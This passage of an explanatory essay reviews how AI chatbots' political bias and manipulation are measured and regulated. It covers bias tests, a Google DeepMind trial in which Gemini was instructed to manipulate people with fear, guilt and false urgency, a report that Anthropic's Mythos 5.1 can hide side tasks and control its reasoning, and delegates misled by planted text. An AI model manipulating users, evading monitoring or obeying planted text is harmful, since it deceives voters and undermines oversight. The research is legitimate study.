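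All six models are now more than a year old. Anthropic still tests new models for even-handedness, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has a section on it.

Anthropic's test would not detect omissions that affect both answers. It would also miss a slant that builds up over a long conversation, because it used only one short prompt at a time.

### Scoring answers to slanted questions

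In *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI graded each answer separately instead of comparing pairs. It used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an emotionally charged conservative one. One conservative question about the southern border, for example, described immigration as an invasion.

GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased), checking for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without a good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions but showed moderate bias on charged ones, especially liberal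 ones. OpenAI's own examples of objective answers didn't score zero, so a low score is hard to interpret except by comparison with other models.

OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses were not about politics. If 4% were political, close to the share in Zu's collection of conversations, then fewer than 0.25% of political responses (0.01/4), or one in 400, would show signs of bias. That is still low, but the estimate depends on OpenAI's own definition of bias and a grader it built. The evaluation also excluded web search, which can affect which parties a chatbot recommends.

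### Changing one fact about the user

Testers can also keep the request the same and change only what the model knows about the user, as Fu and colleagues did with political identity. Fisher and colleagues describe the ideal as "uniform neutrality", which they write as

*M*(*x* | *K*) ≈ *M*(*x* | *L*)

where *M* is the model, *x* is the question, and *K* and *L* are two sets of background facts about the user. A question about how to register to vote, for instance, should get an equally informative answer in a liberal state and a conservative one.

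This method catches tailoring that a user could never see, but it misses slant that every user receives. Testers also have to guess which facts about users matter. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, and a model might respond to only one of them. Some differences are also desirable, since an AI delegate should vote differently for users who want different things. The wording of the test can also reveal something about the user, as Törnberg and Schimmel found when models guessed that an unidentified questioner wanted left-leaning answers.

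### Comparison with a published benchmark

Testers can measure errors directly where a published benchmark exists, as the German and Hungarian studies of party matching did. A mirrored test might have missed the errors they found, because a chatbot can be equally polite and thorough towards every voter and still match many of them to the wrong party.

However, the benchmark has to be correct, and many political questions don't have a correct one. Even in party matching, adding up the distances between a voter's positions and each party's can produce a different winner than adding up the squared distances. For data analysis, the m-value is a partial substitute for a benchmark because it compares a reported result with those of many other acceptable analyses. A developer can also train a model to do well on a published test, so testers need to keep some questions secret.

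### Whether manipulative techniques work

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) measured both a model's answers and their effects on people, which tests of answers alone don't show. The Google DeepMind team ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, covering public policy, investment and health supplements. Some participants talked with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In one version, the researchers instructed the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read cards that argued for one side.

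The researchers counted eight techniques in the policy conversations, including appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency and turning people against an out-group. The percentages below for people's responses come from the study's published counts.

| Public policy | Told to manipulate | Given only the goal | One-sided cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that used a manipulative technique | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
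| People who became much surer of their view | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| People who switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| People who agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| People who donated part of their bonus | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The model used manipulative techniques more than three times as often when told to, but none of the differences in its effect on people was statistically significant. Counting techniques alone would have greatly overstated the difference between the two versions, but measuring only opinions would have missed one version's attempts to frighten or shame people. Such attempts matter even when they fail, because they disregard a person's ability to reason.

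The result doesn't rule out an effect from manipulation. The gap for people who switched sides was 3.7 points, with a margin of error of about six points, so the true effect could range from a loss of about two points to a gain of almost ten. In the health experiments, 55% of people switched when the model had instructions to manipulate, compared with 41% when it had only the goal, a significant difference. Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries, so a test in one country may not predict effects elsewhere.

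Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while attacks on out-groups were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have used appeals to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make them look less effective than they are.

Participants were poor at recognizing the model's bias. On policy, the model argued for one side both when it had instructions to manipulate and when it had only the hidden goal. Participants still gave it an average of 3.5 out of 5 for providing a balanced perspective in the first case and 3.7 in the second.

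The percentages are also less exact than they look, because a language model counted the techniques. The model was right about 95% of the time on clear examples, but it matched human labels only 57% of the time on a deliberately difficult set. Experts agreed with the model only weakly (0.15 on a scale where 0 is chance), and their agreement with ordinary raters was no better than chance.

Simulated users are cheaper than people but less reliable. When language models played the participants, Gemini used manipulative techniques in 64.5% of replies when told to manipulate and in 22.3% when given only the goal. Both rates were more than twice those with real people. A version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range of concern on a test of running influence campaigns, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

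### How many people a trial needs

Small effects require very large trials. Suppose researchers want to detect whether an assistant shifts opinions by one point on a 100-point scale, and that people's opinions have a standard deviation of 25. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Those choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the size of each group:

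*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *σ*²/*δ*²

Here *σ* is the spread of opinions and *δ* is the shift to detect. This gives

*n* = 2 × 7.84 × 625/1 = 9,800

The trial needs 9,800 people who use the assistant and 9,800 who don't. The total of 19,600 is almost twice as many as took part in all nine DeepMind experiments. Halving the size of the shift to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. Detecting a ten-point shift, roughly what openly persuasive chatbots achieved in the British experiment, takes only 98 people per group, while detecting a half-point shift takes 39,200.

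Asking people for their opinions beforehand can reduce the number of people a trial needs. If the first answers have a correlation of 0.8 with the later ones, they account for 0.8² = 64% of the variation, so the trial needs only 36% as many people, or about 3,500 per group. But hidden influence may reach only some users. If only half of them ever raise the subject, the average effect halves and the trial needs four times as many people.

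Manipulation aimed at a small group, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, is even harder to find. If an assistant shifted only 2% of its users, by ten points each, the average shift would be 0.2 points, and an ordinary trial would need 245,000 people per group to detect it. If researchers knew which users were vulnerable, they could test them separately with far fewer people.

Outside auditors can test an assistant's answers much more easily than its effects on users' opinions. To detect that an assistant recommends a party to 55% of one kind of user and 50% of another, they need about 1,560 answers for each kind, which a program can easily collect. To detect a one-point change in opinions, they have to recruit thousands of people for each issue and country, and the developer might replace the model before they finish.

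A developer could run the same trial by giving two versions of its assistant to randomly chosen users who consent. Carroll and colleagues note that companies rarely let outsiders study live systems, because the findings could damage their reputations. Twitter, for example, published parts of its recommendation system but not the trained models' weights. Legally requiring companies to test for these effects on people, which the next section covers, would make the most difference.

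### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can reveal a plan that no single answer would show. If a tester finds reasoning that the user seems religious and that the answer should therefore leave out a particular study, the tester has evidence of intent as well as bias. One such example is enough to justify an investigation, so testers don't need thousands of participants to start one.

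But a model may omit the study out of habit, without mentioning it in its reasoning, and the written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling the content of its reasoning and at completing side tasks undetected. It treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic found no long-term strategic deception when it monitored the model's use inside the company, but that is less reassuring if the model is good at hiding such behaviour. Researchers also study models' internal computations directly. Carroll and colleagues consider this a promising way to assess intent, though the methods are still immature.

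### Does bias need a neutral baseline?

Critics of bias tests object that nobody can measure a slant without knowing what a neutral answer is. Suppose that 60% of the public supports rent control, most economists expect it to reduce the supply of flats, and the user is a tenant who mainly wants to keep her current flat. The assistant has room for ten points in its answer.

| Baseline | A neutral answer | Main weakness |
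|---|---|---|
| The public's average | Six points in favour, four against | Changes with the polls, and a majority can be wrong about facts |
| Equal treatment | Five points on each side | Can make a weak claim look as credible as a strong one |
| Expert evidence | Mostly about the fall in supply | Cannot settle how much tenants' security matters |
| The user's own values | Mostly about whether she can stay | Can reinforce what she already believes |

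An answer about rent control that gives five points on each side is neutral if the standard is equal treatment. The same answer leans against rent control compared with public opinion, and towards it compared with economists' views. Two auditors could therefore correctly report opposite biases in it if one used public opinion as the baseline and the other used economists' views.

Fisher and colleagues argue against full neutrality partly because the political centre is itself a position and declining to take a side can help whichever side is already stronger. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished neutral procedures, neutral aims and neutral effects, and argued that all three cannot hold together. An assistant might present both sides' best evidence under the same rules, without aiming to favour either, and still move most users towards one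 side because its evidence is better. The Center for Human-Compatible AI similarly argues that a shift towards one candidate doesn't prove that a chatbot is biased, because the chatbot may have persuaded people with good arguments.

Fisher and colleagues reply, following the philosopher Joseph Raz, that neutrality can be a matter of degree. They propose eight ways to approximate it, each with a drawback. For example, refusing to answer avoids taking sides but leaves the user without an answer. Presenting every reasonable view informs the user but can overwhelm them, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable. Matching the user's outlook respects their choices but may shield them from opposing arguments.

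Many of the tests also work without a perfectly neutral answer for comparison. If a model writes a careful essay for one party and a careless one for the other, testers can see the unequal treatment without knowing what the ideal essay would say. A false deadline is manipulative whatever the right policy is. The objection is much stronger against claims that a model is a certain number of points left or right of neutral.

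The best baseline depends on the assistant's task. Testers can compare factual answers with expert evidence, check whether requests to argue for opposing sides get equal treatment, and compare party matching or voting on a user's behalf with that user's values. They still have to decide which kind of question they are dealing with. For example, equal treatment makes sense for requests to argue for higher or lower taxes, but not for requests to argue that vaccines do or don't cause autism.

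## What can limit manipulation and hidden bias?

A developer that finds a slant can retrain the model, but that won't help much if the training data doesn't cover a new party, if the user can't see which assumption determined the answer, or if the company earns more from users who feel flattered. People have proposed remedies for all of these problems, but researchers have tested few of them on real voters, and some make another problem worse.

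### Refusing to recommend

The simplest safeguard is for an assistant to refuse to name a party or candidate. This prevents bad matches and stops one company's model from steering millions of votes the same way, but only if the assistant consistently refuses. In the Hungarian and American tests, assistants often didn't, and in Japan, GPT-5 Mini refused right-leaning voters more often than left-leaning ones.

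A refusal that did hold would also keep some voters from finding a party that suits them better, and the German test gives a rough idea of how many. If 1,000 of those voters had followed Gemini's advice, just over 500 would have moved to a party closer to their views on the three issues, and about 120 to one further away. Refusing would have prevented both kinds of move. The voters least interested in politics stood to gain most from the advice, so they would lose most from a refusal. For Tisza supporters in Hungary, refusing would have done more good than harm, because the two chatbots put the correct party first in only one answer out of 20.

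Refusal therefore makes more sense in elections where a model's information is poor. But a chatbot may not detect that its information leaves out a new party, so someone has to test it before each election. Simon similarly proposes that providers give personalised voting advice only if they meet high standards of accuracy, transparency, consistency and accountability. The proposal doesn't set a numerical threshold for any of these. If consistency meant giving the same voter the same answer every time, as a voting advice application does, Gemini would have failed that standard in Germany.

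How much harm a refusal does also depends on where the assistant sends people instead. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) describes a test of ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania that asked how to register, where to vote and who was running. The researchers found no factual errors in 402 responses from January and February 2026, although the Dewey Square Group's test of seven chatbots that October found some. ChatGPT mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of its responses. It did so 88.2% of the time when asked for the nearest polling place, which it couldn't work out without an address, and 33.6% of the time on other questions. It seems to refer people elsewhere reliably only when it can't answer the question itself.

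In early February, during the study, Google search began answering many election questions with only a list of links. This cut a typical answer from about 225 words to nine and raised the number of links from 3.7 to 9.6. A list of links can't contain a slanted summary, but a first-time voter has to work out which of ten websites to trust. States United reports that mentions of the official site fell from 55.6% to zero. The actual drop may be smaller, because the researchers looked for recommendations in the text and the lists may still have included the site.

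### Letting users write the rules

Andrew Hall has built a prototype that lets users decide how their AI adviser should behave. As Free Systems describes it, the user writes a "constitution", a set of principles for giving voting advice, beside a chat with a version of Claude that follows it. A user could add "check every promise against the candidate's voting record", ask the same question again and see what changed.

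This takes the choice of principles away from the company and makes it visible. Hall has used the prototype in teaching but has published no measurements of whether it improves the advice. In his experiment with shareholder votes, small changes in the wording of the principles changed how the model voted, which may be a problem here too. A user can also write a bad rule, such as "use only sources I agree with", which an assistant could follow exactly and still flatter its user.

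Most people are unlikely to write a constitution. The reader of Hall's essay who wanted an adviser that asks questions suggested starting from an opinion the user already holds, then asking only about issues that divide the remaining candidates. Suppose three candidates all support the user's position on housing, but one opposes a higher sales tax and the other two support it. If the user opposes the tax, one question is enough. If the user supports it, a second question can separate the other two. This is much quicker than a 30-item questionnaire, but the adviser chooses the questions, so a user who cares about policing might never learn that the candidates disagree about it.

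### Showing what an answer depends on

Before replying, an assistant could also rerun the question with different wording or a different value for a contested assumption, and tell the user if the answer changes. On a policy question, it could give the discount rate at which a project stops being worthwhile, or show the spread of results from many reasonable analyses.

The German results suggest that running each party-matching request twice would miss more than half of the cases where Gemini disagreed with the congruence formula. Gemini gave 15% of voters a different party on the second run, and an assistant could warn those voters that its advice was unstable. But Gemini disagreed with the formula for 32% of voters, so even if every unstable answer was one of those mismatches, 17% of voters would receive a mismatch without a warning. To find a consistent lean, such as the extra recommendations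 for the AfD, the assistant would have to change the assumption behind that lean, for example by using the experts' party positions instead of its own.

These checks use more computing power and give people more to read. A general warning needs less of both and has better evidence behind it. In the experiment by Orchinik and Rand, telling people beforehand that models can be one-sided cut the change in their opinions by almost half. But people may stop noticing a warning they see every day.

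### Keeping the final vote with the user

The main safeguard for an AI delegate is that the user casts or approves the vote. This protects against prediction errors and manipulation through text planted in the material that delegates read. Such text has misled delegates, including a proxy voter that Hall's team tested.

Asking users to approve votes takes up time the delegate was meant to save. Imagine a ballot with 200 questions. The delegate has high confidence in its answers to 150 and gets 90% of those right. It has low confidence in the other 50 and gets 60% right. If it votes without asking, it makes 15 + 20 = 35 mistakes. If it asks its user about the 50 low-confidence questions, and the user has a settled view on each, 15 mistakes remain. The user could catch those too by checking all 200 answers, but by the hundredth question many users would probably approve whatever they saw.

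This only works if the delegate can detect its own uncertainty. It should also ask first about what matters most to its user, which almost none of the agents in the Stanford class had learned to do. Approval offers less protection against influence, because a user who has read only the delegate's summary of a measure judges it on the facts the delegate selected.

### Better information for assistants to read

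Some bad advice comes from the information an assistant draws on. In Free Systems, Hall proposes that election commissions or nonpartisan organisations publish party positions in a standard format that any AI system can look up. Voting advice applications already compile such data from parties' own answers and expert judgement. A chatbot that used it would have information about parties as new as Tisza and would rely less on whichever party runs the most accessible website, a problem that occurred in Japan. The chatbot would still need a way to weigh one issue against another, and whoever publishes the data would have to choose the issues and word the questions.

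A list of candidates would be easier to agree on, and election offices already keep correct lists that chatbots need. When States United asked about candidates for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9% of its answers. Those answers contained an average of 5.6 links to Wikipedia, and hardly any answers about candidates linked directly to a state election site.

Chatbots could also send people to a voting advice application where one exists, as Simon recommends, but the voters who would gain most from advice may not follow the link. A chatbot could instead collect a voter's opinions in conversation and pass them to the application's published formula, which would combine an easy interface with a formula that outsiders can check. None of the studies described here tested this with real voters.

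Access to independent journalism matters because parties' descriptions of themselves are advertising. Hall suggests that newspapers license their articles to AI companies or supply them in structured feeds instead of blocking AI companies. Many national outlets in the United States have moved toward doing this, but much of the press elsewhere has not. The benefit may be limited, since web search was at most part of the problem in Japan. Deals with only a few large newspapers could also introduce a new slant.

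### Campaigns that write for machines

Campaigns can adapt to AI readers as they adapted to television and search engines. Free Systems predicts that parties will publish policy pages designed for language models and ask AI companies to represent their positions accurately. A party that doesn't could be left out of the answers voters see.

Some of this would help voters, because clear policy statements make it easier to match them with small parties. But a campaign also controls how many pages it publishes and what they leave out. If a candidate promises cheaper housing on 40 web pages, while one news report records that she voted against every housing bill, an assistant that summarises whatever it finds most often will repeat the promise. Checking claims against voting records, as Hall recommends, would help only where someone has done the reporting.

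### What European law covers

Two European laws apply to parts of the problem. The AI Act dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

| European rule | What it covers | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practices | Manipulation that causes or is likely to cause significant harm | Since 2 February 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | AI intended to influence elections or how people vote | From 2 December 2027 |
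| Digital Services Act | Risks to elections from very large platforms and search engines | To ChatGPT by January 2027 |

The ban on manipulation has several conditions, so it may cover fewer of the cases in earlier sections than it seems to. It applies only if a system uses subliminal, deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques. These must seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A regulator doesn't have to prove that the company intended these effects.

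If an assistant plays on a user's guilt about an elderly parent to win a vote on a bus tax, its technique might be the kind the ban covers. The regulator would still have to show that the technique was likely to change the user's decision, and detecting even a one-point shift in opinion can take almost 20,000 people. It would also have to argue that a changed vote on a bus tax is a significant harm. The ban therefore seems better suited to fraud or encouragement of self-harm than to political slant.

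The high-risk category requires providers to assess and reduce risks and to make sure their systems are accurate, so it addresses bad matching more directly, though it does not prohibit anything. Its rules for election systems were originally due to apply in August 2026. A 2026 amendment postponed them by 16 months, partly because the technical standards that companies need were not ready. France's presidential election, due in spring 2027, will take place before the rules apply.

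### Does a general chatbot count as high-risk?

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classifies systems by what they are intended to do. An AI system that recommends parties based on a voter's views is high-risk, and so is a chatbot that a campaign uses to win support. A questionnaire with a fixed scoring rule is not high-risk, because it doesn't count as an AI system. General chatbots also fall outside the category if they have sufficient safeguards, for example if they clearly say they cannot give voting advice or if they provide only neutral, factual information about elections.

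*Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), by EPD, a network of European democracy organisations, infers that a chatbot without such safeguards can count as a voting advice tool. It welcomes this but criticises the draft for never stating it as a clear rule. A chatbot that begins with a disclaimer and then ranks the parties, as in Hungary, is a particularly awkward case because the disclaimer is formally a safeguard but hardly a sufficient one.

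The law firm DLA Piper (2026) emphasises another part of the same rules. It argues that the user of a general-purpose tool decides its purpose and may take on the provider's duties if that purpose is high-risk. This makes sense for a company that turns ChatGPT into a recruitment tool, but little sense for a voter at home, whose personal use is exempt from the duties the Act places on those who use AI systems. If a court followed this reading, nobody might be responsible for the voting advice.

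The draft also gives companies a reason to have their chatbots refuse to help voters, since refusing avoids the high-risk duties that apply even to careful voter matching. Its example of objective information is a link to a party's official website, the kind of source that seems to have misled chatbots in Japan. EPD expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that they will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

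### The Digital Services Act and its enforcement

The Digital Services Act may affect the largest chatbot sooner. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. Its announcement, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, says OpenAI must now assess and reduce several kinds of risk, including harm to electoral processes.

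The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the status of the ordinary chat function is unsettled. They think OpenAI may have to include it as a "related system". If OpenAI doesn't include it, the rules would cover a party recommendation that ChatGPT finds on the web, but might not cover the same recommendation if it came from the model's training.

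OpenAI will also have to undergo independent audits, publish a record of the adverts it shows and give approved researchers data for studying risks to society. Access to this data could help most in detecting manipulation and bias, because outsiders currently have to guess what real users see. AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group, is already using the same right of access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Researchers without approval can get only public data, which won't include private conversations.

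DSA enforcement so far has concentrated on other harms. *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (Sarah K, 2026) focuses on children's safety and addictive design. The Commission is also investigating Grok, which X users used to make sexualised images of real people, including at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks what regulators can achieve against more contested content if they can't enforce the rules in a case like that. Politically slanted answers, such as one about rent control, fall into that more contested category.

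### The American order on neutrality

The United States has taken a narrower approach. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Suppliers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and to obtain from suppliers basic documentation and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

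The exception for visible judgements is sensible because it rewards suppliers for disclosing instructions that would otherwise be hidden. But the word "intentionally" excludes default stances that emerge unplanned from training, and most of the slants described in earlier sections seem to be of this kind. The order also names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out and gives no conservative example, so suppliers can guess which slant the government will look for.

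The order doesn't apply to assistants sold to the public, although a company might prefer to train one model for both markets. Agencies enforce the order through their contracts, and a supplier that breaks the terms can lose its contract and have to pay for replacing its system. These disputes can stay private, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the order has changed any model.

### Several models or one neutral one?

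Because people disagree about what counts as a neutral answer, some would prefer a choice of models with different, openly stated outlooks, which voters could treat as they treat newspapers. This would address the danger of one hidden slant reaching everyone, but users might choose the model that flatters them.

For example, suppose half of voters stand at 30 on a 100-point scale, the other half at 70, and each model moves its users two points towards its own side.

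| | Left-leaning half | Right-leaning half | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 70 | 50 | 40 |
| Everyone uses one left-leaning model | 28 | 68 | 48 | 40 |
| Each side uses a model that agrees with it | 28 | 72 | 50 | 44 |
| Each side uses a model that disagrees with it | 32 | 68 | 50 | 36 |

Letting people choose their model removes the shift in average opinion that could decide an election, but it moves the two sides further apart if people choose models they agree with. Some might not, since the Americans surveyed by Hall, Westwood and Grimmer preferred answers without a slant, at least when judging them calmly.

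The market also offers less choice than the number of products suggests, partly because many models have similar default stances. According to Pew figures cited by States United, 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, far more than use any other chatbot. The same figures show that 60% read the AI summaries above search results, which appear automatically. An assistant that remembers years of conversations is also hard to leave. Rules that let people take that history to a competitor would make switching easier, but they would also give the new assistant the same information about how to please them.

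### A duty of loyalty

Lawyers and doctors must put the interests of their clients and patients ahead of their own, and some legal scholars want to extend a similar duty to technology companies. Jack Balkin, in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), argued that companies that collect sensitive information from people who depend on them should not use it against those people. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog, in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021), proposed barring companies from designing products or using data in ways that conflict with the best interests of people who trust them. Both proposals were mainly about personal data, but they also fit an assistant that has learned its user's politics and weaknesses.

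A duty of loyalty would cover conduct that other rules miss. An assistant would breach the duty if it used a user's guilt to win a vote, or if it left out a relevant study because its developer disliked the conclusion, even if every sentence it wrote was true. Training that penalises a system for changing its users' preferences could become one way for companies to show they had taken care.

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, which conflict with loyalty to users if the business depends on holding users' attention. Unlike a doctor, who does not usually earn more by keeping patients ill, a company may earn more by flattering its users. Khan and Pozen feared that a vague duty would leave such business models in place and distract from stronger measures, such as limiting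 companies' size. A user who received slanted advice would also struggle to prove any loss, because a vote has no monetary value.

The duty would also revive the dispute over whether a representative should act as a delegate or a trustee. If the tenant asks her assistant to make the case for rent control, loyalty could mean writing it as well as possible, or first telling her that the policy may not get her a flat. A lawyer would normally give the warning and then follow the client's instructions. Courts would probably find it much easier to stop an assistant from taking a party's money to recommend that party than to decide whether the assistant should have argued with its user.
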